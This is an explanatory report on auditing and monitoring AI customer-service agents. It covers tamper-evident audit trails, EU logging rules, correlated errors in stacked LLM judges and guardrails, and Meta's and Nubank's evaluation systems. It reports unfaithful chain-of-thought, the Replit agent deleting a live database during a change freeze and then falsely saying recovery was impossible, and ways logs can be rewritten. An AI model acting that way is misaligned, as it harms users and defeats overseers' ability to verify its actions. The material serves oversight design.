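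Privacy is harder to deal with because a full record of a cancellation contains the customer's messages, travel plans and perhaps the illness that made them cancel. Holloran warns that a monitoring vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access and limiting how long companies keep the data. Lineage can help when a customer asks for deletion, because the links show which summaries came from the deleted messages. But deletion removes evidence. An airline that erased its episodes after 30 days might still have the model names showing that its judge had changed, but it could not run the new judge on the March episodes.

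## Audit trails: records that an outsider can check

An airline tracing a wrongful cancellation through its own records has little reason to doubt them. But a customer disputing the cancellation or a regulator investigating it does, because the airline wrote the records and may have changed them since. Wang and colleagues make this point in their survey of agent traces. A log that the operator can edit is good enough for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but not for an audit.

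### Auditability

An agent is auditable if someone outside the team can establish what it did, under which version and on whose authority. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish auditability from auditing, which is reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and from accountability, which is determining whether the agent complied and who is responsible. They argue that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable, and they divide auditability into five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the cancelled reservation.

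| Dimension | Question for the cancelled reservation |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Can an auditor find the cancellation and the reservation number the agent sent? |
| Lifecycle coverage | Do the records cover approvals as well as the episode itself? |
| Policy checkability | Do they contain the facts needed to apply the cancellation rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | Can an auditor tell which agent acted, and who was responsible for it? |
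| Evidence integrity | Would an auditor notice if someone had altered the records? |

An airline can monitor its agent without making it auditable. Staff watching a live chart may spot a rise in cancellations, but if nobody keeps the data behind the chart, an outsider has nothing to check a month later. Transparency means disclosing information, for example by publishing a description of the model and its tests, but such a document describes the system at one moment and doesn't cover individual cancellations. An explanation gives a reason for an action, but a plausible reason can be wrong. An audit often doesn't need an explanation, because the booking record and the policy are enough to show that the agent should not have cancelled, even if nobody finds out why it did.

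### What an audit trail records

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an audit trail that follows a model from its training or selection to its daily use. It combines technical records with the decisions people made about the system. For a company that buys its model from a supplier, the main entries would be these:

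| Stage | Technical records | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Name, version, licence, supplier's documentation | Who owns the project and who authorised it |
| Adapting and testing | Training data, prompts, tools, guardrails, test results | Who approved the release, for what use and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Version in service, settings, time of each change | Who approved the launch, any limit to a pilot group, who may reverse it |
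| Operation | Usage, guardrail activity, repeated checks, incidents | Who handled each incident, what evidence they used, what they decided |

Engineering tools already collect many of the technical records, but decisions are often in email threads and tickets, so Ojewale and colleagues give each decision its own entry in the audit trail. An approval authorises something, such as a release. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, their reason, the versions concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents.

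Suppose an airline's tests show before release that its agent sometimes cancels a reservation without opening it. A manager signs a waiver that allows the release on condition that staff approve every cancellation until 31 March, by which time engineers expect to have fixed the fault. The fix is late, but the approvals still stop on 31 March, and on 9 April the agent cancels a reservation against the policy. The trace of that episode shows only the agent's mistake, while the audit trail, which includes the waiver, also shows that the manager knew about the fault and that nobody renewed the waiver.

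Ojewale and colleagues give the example of an invented bank whose chatbot, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages, while loan officers make the lending decisions. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage which the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt and settings were in use that day, which customers had access, and who had approved the deployment and any emergency changes. If this information is scattered across several systems, staff have to piece the timeline together. With an audit trail, they can look it up by the deployment's identifier. They still have to analyse the logs and interview colleagues to find out why the advice was bad, because an audit trail shows the order of events but not what caused them.

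Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source library that implements part of the design. Its component for live services stores a fingerprint of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved conversation is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it, so the bank would have to keep the transcripts elsewhere. The library shows that a developer can add such logging with little code. The researchers leave to future work whether auditors can use the results and whether developers behave differently when they know an audit is possible.

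### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An outsider also needs to know that the entries are still as someone first wrote them. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

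fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

Suppose the airline's agent looked up the reservation, saw no grounds for cancelling it, and cancelled it anyway. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened from the 64 characters of a real SHA-256 fingerprint to four.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, look-up: economy, booked nine days ago, no insurance | START | a41c |
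| 2 | 14:03, cancellation tool called, reservation cancelled | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 14:04, refund issued | 7be0 | c95f |

An employee later wants the cancellation to look legitimate and changes "economy" to "business class" in entry 1.

1. A checking program recomputes the fingerprint of entry 1 and gets e07d. The stored fingerprint is a41c, so the edit is exposed.
2. To hide it, the employee replaces a41c with e07d in entry 1. Entry 2 still gives a41c as the previous fingerprint, so the program reports a broken link there.
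3. The employee corrects that link too, which changes the fingerprint of entry 2 and breaks the link from entry 3.
4. After recomputing entry 3 as well, the employee has a consistent chain again. It now ends in 19b6 instead of c95f.

The employee would have to recompute every later entry, and there could be millions, but a computer can do that quickly. *aiAuthZ (2026)*, which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls, acknowledges that only a fingerprint kept outside the system can expose such a complete rewrite. The system's checker does catch smaller changes. It reports the first break it finds and distinguishes between a gap in the numbering, a wrong link and altered content.

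Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the auditor already knows the last fingerprint or the number of entries.

### Fingerprints and logs held by others

The company can solve this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service or a public log that accepts additions but no changes. Some systems use a blockchain. An auditor who gets c95f from the timestamping service will see that a chain ending in 19b6 is not the original. The outside party receives only the fingerprint, so it learns nothing about the customer. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), this can prove that a record existed in a particular form when the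 fingerprint was handed over. Without an outside party, an auditor checking a tamper-evident log still has to trust the company that runs it.

If the airline sends a fingerprint every hour, on the hour, an employee would have until 15:00 to rewrite the 14:03 cancellation undetected. Sending one after every write would reduce that time to seconds.

Outside timestamps still can't show that an entry was true when the agent or its software wrote it, or that nothing is missing. If the software originally recorded an economy booking as "business class", the chain preserves the error. If it never recorded the cancellation, the chain still passes verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with blockchain timestamps, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Its system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event does.

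*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats integrity and completeness as separate conditions. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries that exist, but to check whether any are missing, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write.

Zhao recommends comparing the two records in both directions. For example, the agent's log lists 412 cancellations in March, while the booking system lists 415 made through the agent's account. The agent's software may have failed to log the extra three. If a cancellation appears only in the agent's log, the software may have recorded an action that never took effect. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because a missing entry and a false entry would offset each other.

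*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. The paper argues that an agent's own log is weak evidence because the code that misbehaves also writes the log. For a refund, the payment company could sign the receipt, and the airline could not alter it without invalidating the signature. The method depends on other companies agreeing to issue receipts. A receipt also shows only that the payment company received the refund request, not whether the airline's policy allowed the refund.

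Sometimes the customer holds the second record. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The screenshot established what the chatbot had written but not why the answer was wrong, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. Screenshots are easy to forge, so a customer might have more trouble if the airline produced a different transcript.

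### Claims that records can settle

Even good records cannot settle a vague claim. Zhao considers the statement "a person approves every external email", made by an invented firm whose agent sends documents to people outside it. The statement does not specify a period or say what counts as approval, so an auditor could not tell which records would disprove it. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things in advance:

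- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records needed, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to authorise the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends the email. Three systems keep separate records. The agent logs what it did, an authorisation server logs what people permitted, and the mail gateway logs what left the firm and computes a fingerprint of each attachment.

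For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment, and the authorisation came four seconds before delivery. Another email has only a confirmation from the agent's chat window. The authorisation server's log is complete for that period and contains no matching permission, so this email contradicts the claim about March. For a third email, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving data, so nobody can tell whether a person authorised it. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

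One proven violation disproves a claim about all of an agent's actions, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records are complete. An airline that says "our agent made no forbidden cancellations in March" would need the policy version, each booking record as it stood at the time, and a list of cancellations from the booking system. A random sample without violations would not be enough, because it only puts an upper limit on the violation rate.

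Zhao also distinguishes a confirmation from an authorisation. A log entry stating that "the user confirmed" does not show which action the user confirmed, whereas an authorisation that includes the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint does. If the agent changed either afterwards, the authorisation would no longer match the action. For a cancellation, the equivalent would be a staff approval that includes the reservation number and the refund amount. Neither kind of record can show what the person understood when approving.

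### Does a complete log make a company accountable?

Logging everything an airline's agent does can help people hold the right person responsible for its actions, but logging is not enough by itself. Without records, the airline could deny that the agent had cancelled a reservation, and the customer could do little about it. But even a complete record of actions may contain no reliable reasons for them, and it has no effect unless someone reads it and can act on what they find.

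A company can log the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, if the provider supplies it, but this reasoning may not show why the model acted as it did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

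The evaluation organisation METR reached a more favourable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hints were so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used them. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. An airline's case is probably closer to the simple hints, because deciding to cancel a reservation when the customer insists doesn't require a long calculation. Both studies tested models that are old by late 2026, and the written reasoning of newer models may be more or less revealing.

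The reasons an agent gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it answered that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data. Lemkin disproved the second claim by using the restore function, but nobody could check the first against the system in the same way, since it was text the model generated in reply to a question.

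The reasoning text gives an auditor a record of what the agent wrote and can help the auditor decide what to examine. To judge the cancellation, the auditor needs the facts the agent received, the policy clause that applied, and the result of any guardrail check. It is easier to hold people to the reasons they give. If the manager in the earlier example wrote "low risk, few cancellations per day" in the waiver, an auditor can count the cancellations.

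At 20 minutes an episode, reading the records of 10,000 episodes would take about 3,300 hours. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that as agents work faster, checking their work becomes the bottleneck. Their software groups the raw records into larger steps and links each claim an agent makes to the actions and checks that support it, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence. They demonstrate it on examples from data analysis and coding, so the time it would save in customer service is unknown. An airline could also have software compare all cancellations with the booking system and give people only the mismatches and a random sample to read.

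The people who read the records must also be able to act on what they find. An employee who discovers ten forbidden cancellations but can't suspend the cancellation tool can only report them. The privacy professionals' association IAPP argues that real evidence of human oversight consists of a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It notes that companies often offer an organisation chart instead. The audit trail will serve only the company unless someone outside it has a legal right to see the records.

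### Who must keep records, and for how long

The EU AI Act's specific duties to log what an AI system does apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they were not yet in force in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of Annex III uses, and lifts, toys and vehicles as examples of the products.

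Three articles of the EU AI Act assign duties to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers. Deployers must also give the people who oversee the system the necessary training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

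Six months is the minimum, and companies must choose a period that suits the system's purpose. A complaint like the one about BankGPT could easily arrive after six months. Banks and other financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so that law sets the retention period.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, the article largely leaves open which events to log. It does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering, so a company could comply and still have logs that an outsider cannot check.

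The airline's cancellation agent is probably exempt. Annex III does not list cancelling reservations, and the law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. BankGPT is harder to classify. Answering questions about mortgages is not credit scoring, but the chatbot also estimates what customers can afford. Under the draft guidelines, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole, so the bank might have to treat the chatbot as high-risk if its estimates fed into a credit-scoring model.

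The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that came into service before the relevant starting date, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision does not specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change, which could matter a great deal for agents whose models change every few months.

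Record-keeping rules for brokers mostly depend on the kind of record, whatever software produced it. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms must keep records of calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if their regulator asks. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep business communications for three years and some other records for six. An agent that discusses orders with a broker's clients would probably create such records.

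| Rule | Who must comply | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| MiFID II, Article 16 | EU investment firms | Calls and messages about client orders | Five years, or up to seven on request |
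| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Business communications | Three years |

The SEC rule goes further than the AI Act on tampering. Under amendments adopted in 2022, brokers must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or use a system that can recreate the original record and that logs every change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person responsible.

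Standards for agents are voluntary and mostly unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for organisations to decide when to record event logs, and to record them at least while a system is in use. Zhao compares several drafts that were current in September 2026. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. An airline that recorded only these fields would know that its agent had requested a cancellation, but not which reservation it was for. Guidance from OWASP, a software-security foundation, does call for such details. NIST's draft on documentation covers datasets and models, and leaves complete systems to future work.

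### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records and the defence of legal claims. The law firm Osborne Clarke's redline of the amended AI Act (2026) shows that the Act leaves the GDPR in force. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act set a six-month retention period but allow data-protection law to set a different one.

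The AI Act's logging duties don't apply to an airline whose agent is not high-risk, so the airline can't cite the Act as its reason for keeping conversations. It needs another justification, such as defending itself against customers' claims, and a retention period that fits that purpose. It may be able to justify keeping the record of a disputed cancellation for as long as the customer can sue. Keeping every conversation that long, including those in which someone only asked about baggage, would be harder to justify.

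Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* separates the content from the evidence. It encrypts the stored content and computes the chain from a fingerprint of the content and the decision, such as "allowed". When the retention period ends, the system clears the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry that records the redaction. An auditor can still verify the chain and see, for example, that the system allowed an action at 14:03.

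However, the auditor can no longer see whether the action was right. Wang and colleagues point out that removing data for privacy can remove what a verifier would need. For cancellations, the airline could keep a short record of the cabin class, booking time, insurance status, flight status and policy version for longer than it keeps the conversation. An auditor could then apply most of the cancellation rule without the customer's name or messages. An insurance claim based on illness is an exception, because the auditor would have to know the reason for cancelling, which is among the most sensitive facts in the full record.

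Fingerprints can reveal personal data too. A six-character reservation code made of letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, and a computer can hash all of them within minutes. Anyone who has the fingerprint of such a code can therefore find the code. To prevent this, the airline can add a long random number to the content before hashing it, store that number with the content, and delete both together.

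Deleted data can also survive in copies outside the log. Ding and colleagues describe deletion requests that take effect in only some of an agent's stores, so information from a deleted record remains in material derived from it, such as a summary in the agent's memory. The log would correctly show that the original record was deleted, but the agent could still use information about the customer's illness in its next conversation. To check for this, the airline can follow the lineage links from the deleted record and add the result to the audit trail.

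## How the methods work together in practice

The five methods need different information, act at different times and miss different problems. For example, an audit trail can prove that an agent cancelled a reservation, but the company still needs a guardrail that could have stopped the cancellation and someone to decide whether it was wrong.

| Method | Question it answers | What it must know | When it acts | Typical miss | Main cost |
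|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Did the agent act correctly? | Policy, full trace, records as they stood | Days or weeks later | Any episode nobody reads | 20 minutes or more per episode |
| LLM judge | Does the episode meet the rubric? | Trace, rubric, and the policy or a note on the right answer | Minutes later | A forbidden write in a polite conversation | About 0.3 to 10 cents per reading |
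| Guardrail | May this action go ahead? | The proposed action, the rule, current records, the conversation | Before the action | Rules nobody encoded, and actions the agent wrongly omits | Delay and false blocks |
| Lineage | Which sources and versions led to this result? | Links between actions, documents, prompts and models | Records during the episode, helps afterwards | Links the software never captured | Engineering time and storage |
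| Audit trail | Can an outsider confirm what happened and who approved it? | Actions, approvals, and fingerprints held by someone else | Records throughout, helps in a dispute | Events nobody recorded | Storage, outside services, privacy work |

Only human labels, LLM judges and guardrails produce verdicts. Lineage and audit trails provide evidence for checking those verdicts, but neither would flag the forbidden cancellation by itself.

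### Does stacking checks multiply safety?

Companies often run several checks in a row because an error then has to get past all of them. The argument is that if each check misses 20% of forbidden actions, two checks will both miss only 4% (20% × 20%), and three will all miss only 0.8%.

The multiplication works only if the second check does as well on the actions the first one missed as it does on the rest. That is unlikely if some forbidden actions are harder to recognise than others. For two checks that each miss a share p, and whose misses have a correlation of r,

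share both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.5, the share of forbidden actions that both checks miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second check therefore misses 60% of the forbidden actions that got past the first.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text patterns and four LLM judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as deleting a production database or publishing a password. The checks should block 560 of these actions.

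| Pair of checks | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, shared errors with the other judges about as strongly, so switching vendors helped little. Combining patterns with a judge worked much better. Yang concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the patterns' errors and the judge's, because the sample was too small to establish independence.

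A check can make independent errors and still be of little use. The patterns missed 46 of 87 forbidden actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not designed for, so adding them there would stop only about half of the forbidden actions that a judge let through. Improving a check also doesn't always improve the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the patterns' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Before adding a check, a company should therefore count the errors it catches that the existing checks miss.

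Im's episodes illustrate the same point. The expected-write check passed about 51% of the episodes that gold-state scoring failed. Requiring episodes to pass both that check and the LLM judge would still have let through about 49%. The two methods' errors were close to independent, but the judge passed 92% of these episodes, so it caught few that the check missed.

Stacking checks also adds false alarms, because any one check can stop an action. Two guardrails that each wrongly block 5% of legitimate actions will together block 9.75% if their errors are independent, and about 7.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Shared errors therefore reduce the total number of false alarms, although they let more forbidden actions through when the checks miss the same ones.

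Yang's results may not carry over to an airline. All three sets of actions came from the project that built the patterns, and that project had tuned the patterns on one of the sets. No attacker was trying to get around the checks. On 558 risky command-line snippets from another team, every check missed most cases, and the errors of patterns and judges overlapped more. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough.

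### Meta's business agents

At Meta, Luo and Gao combined LLM judges and human reviewers in a four-step system for agents that answer customers on behalf of merchants.

1. Separate judges each answer one yes/no question about a conversation, such as whether the agent invented a fact, took the right action or followed the merchant's procedure. They all draw on one versioned store of evidence, so two judges cannot score the same conversation against different price lists.
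2. Explicit rules combine the answers into one of seven outcomes. If any judge finds a fault in what the agent did, the conversation counts as an agent-caused failure. A separate branch looks for information the merchant never supplied, and a conversation can have both problems.
3. For a sample of conversations, a human reviewer gives a label without seeing the judges' output. If the two agree, that label is final. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judges' reasoning, then decides.
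4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. Depending on what went wrong, the team corrects the label, rewrites the guideline or changes a judge.

Dividing failures by cause lets the team see whether Meta or the merchant has to fix each one. Many teams lack this information. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found teams that collected evaluation results but could not act on them because they could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure.

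Meta's judges had been in production for over a year when auditors first measured the whole system on live traffic. The table gives Youden's J at each audit.

| Audit | Agent-caused failures | Missing merchant information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

In the first audit, the judges detected agent-caused failures no better than chance. Luo and Gao write that each component's measurements had looked acceptable, and that combining judges with human reviewers had hidden the problem.

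The rules for combining answers could explain such a result, although the paper does not establish the cause. Suppose ten judges each wrongly report a fault in 3% of good conversations, and one report is enough to fail the conversation. If their errors are independent, the system will fail 26% of good conversations. A company therefore has to measure the accuracy of the combined verdict as well as that of each judge.

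Luo and Gao also compared how well LLM judges alone, people alone and the combined process determined whether the agent had completed the customer's task. For precision and recall, a completed task counts as a positive result. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Agent | Process | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judges only | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
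| A | People only | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A | Combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B | Judges only | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B | People only | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.36 |
| B | Combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combined process did best on every measure for both agents. However, the study had no confidence intervals or paired significance tests for these comparisons, and the samples may have been small. The percentages for Agent A fit a sample of only 78 conversations. If that was the sample size, the combined process was right on 64, the judges on 59 and the people on 53.

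The combined process also made more errors than independent checks would. For Agent A, the judges failed to recognise 46.2% of completed tasks and the people 26.9%. If those errors were independent, both would have missed 12.4%, and a perfect second reviewer would have corrected the rest, but the combined process missed 23.1%. Either the judges and people often made the same mistake, so nobody escalated the conversation, or the second reviewer often chose the wrong label. Seeing the judges' reasoning could contribute to the reviewer's wrong choices, since a model's suggestions can sway people.

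In a continuous record for one agent, the LLM judges and human reviewers both improved over four and a half months. The judges' J for agent-caused failures rose by 0.55, while the reviewers' J on the four outcomes measured rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Guidelines, judges, reviewer training and audit samples all changed in that period, so the record does not show which change helped. Over the next ten weeks, neither group improved further, and the judges lost about two fifths of their gain on missing merchant information.

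After that, the human labels always matched the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat human accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. An audit that never finds an error may no longer be independent, so a company should watch for perfect agreement as well as falling scores.

### Nubank's support agents

Meta compared its evaluators with audited labels. Nubank, which has more than 100 million customers, also tested whether better scores before release led to happier customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank built judges for an agent that handles questions about undelivered cards.

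Three operations analysts labelled each example and explained their answers in writing, and the majority label became the reference. The team then used a program called GEPA to improve the judges' prompts. In each round, GEPA used a stronger model to generate a new prompt from the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations. The team used 40% of the examples to generate prompts, 30% to choose among them and 30% for the final test.

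| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner answer | First prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of card-delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Optimisation improved all four judges, most clearly the one that checks the use of delivery data. The result for the customer input judge is much less certain, because that judge was tested on only 27 examples (30% of 90). Its accuracy of 88.9% means it got 24 right, three more than a rule that always gave the more common answer. The 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 71% to 98%. Gupta and colleagues report an interval of plus or minus zero, but that covers only the variation between five runs on the same examples.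 They also built a fifth judge to check whether the agent had fully resolved the request, but they do not report its accuracy.

The team also measured whether seven language models gave the same verdicts with the same prompt. For card-reissue failures, the optimised prompt brought GPT-5 and o3 to a kappa of 0.95. This shows that the prompt left the models little room for interpretation, but they could still agree on wrong answers. The judge that the team tested for accuracy was wrong on 18% of test examples with that prompt.

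The paper reports that, with the first prompt, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer to every card-reissue example. That would make it right at most 51.1% of the time, but the table gives 77.8% for that model and prompt.

Nubank then tested agents on live customers, starting each card-delivery version at 1% of traffic. To measure satisfaction, it used a transactional net promoter score, which is based on asking customers right after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without a human agent.

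| Agent | Change in satisfaction score | Change in self-service rate | Gap to expert human agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 points | +2.9 points | −23.6 points |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Satisfaction rose for all five agents. The card-delivery agent's gain is partly due to its weak first version, which could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Later versions could look up deliveries and reissue cards.

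Card-delivery versions with fewer failures in pre-release tests tended to have more satisfied customers. The two best versions reduced the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37. Gupta and colleagues conclude that pre-release test scores reliably predict results with customers.

The evidence supports only a modest conclusion about how evaluator scores relate to customer satisfaction. The team used the same scores to screen out weak versions before live testing, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked the rejected ones. Later versions also gained new tools, which could have improved both scores and satisfaction, so the scores may not detect other kinds of improvement. The relationship also differed between agents. For debt management, evaluator failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two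 kinds of failure fell by more than 11 points each, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

To properly test the link between judge scores and customer satisfaction, Nubank could have released a few safe versions of the agent that the judges scored poorly, each to a small share of customers. Even a strong link would leave a forbidden cancellation undetected, because the customer who received it would probably give the agent a high score. The bank has other safeguards against wrong actions, including mandatory compliance checks and a log of the inputs and outputs of every tool call.

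### How common each method is

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Among respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules.

These percentages come from 31 people, because every question was optional and most of the 86 eligible respondents skipped this one. The 95% interval for human checking runs from about 55% to 88%. The intervals for judges and rules overlap so much that either could be the more common. The paper's summary describes 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share who used it at all. That share covers people who approve an action beforehand as well as those who label episodes afterwards.

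Twelve of the 16 respondents who used LLM judges combined them with human checking. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, so most could not have used gold-state scoring. Those 15 teams relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring.

A newer survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, produced a different ranking. According to APMdigest's *Enterprises are hitting agentic AI inflection point*, the top methods were data-quality checks at 50%, human review of outputs at 47% and monitoring for drift or anomalies at 41%. Dynatrace also lists logs and traces among the top methods, and reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. The two surveys had different respondents and answer options, so the lower figure for human review does not show that companies have cut back on it.

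### Deciding what people should read

Most companies use people for at least some checking but cannot afford to have them read every episode. They need routing rules to select which episodes people read, and each kind of rule misses some problems.

Meta's rule sends a conversation to a stronger reviewer when the judges and the first reviewer disagree. This improves the labels but saves little labour, because a person has already read every sampled conversation. The rule also cannot catch an error that the judges and the first reviewer both made.

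Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an LLM judge rate its confidence in each verdict. Experts read the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This saves labour, but the random sample is essential because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

Nubank's agent hands the customer to a person when it has low confidence in its answer, cannot retrieve the necessary data or faces a situation its procedures don't cover. If an agent confidently but wrongly classified a reservation as eligible for cancellation, these conditions would not trigger a handoff. Rules based on recorded facts avoid this problem. An airline could review every cancellation made without first looking up the reservation, and every refund above a certain amount, regardless of the agent's confidence.

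Escalation also makes guardrails harder to measure, because sending an action to a person neither allows nor blocks it. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that called for a block. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 actions counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. Five of the study's conclusions depended on this choice, and counting reviews as caught favoured that judge each time.

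The miss rate depends on what the reviewers do. It would be 3.1% if they wrongly approved one in five of those actions, and 9.8% if nobody was available to review them and the system let them through after a delay. A company should therefore record each reviewer's decision and measure how often the judge and reviewer together let a forbidden action through.

### Deciding whether to release a new version

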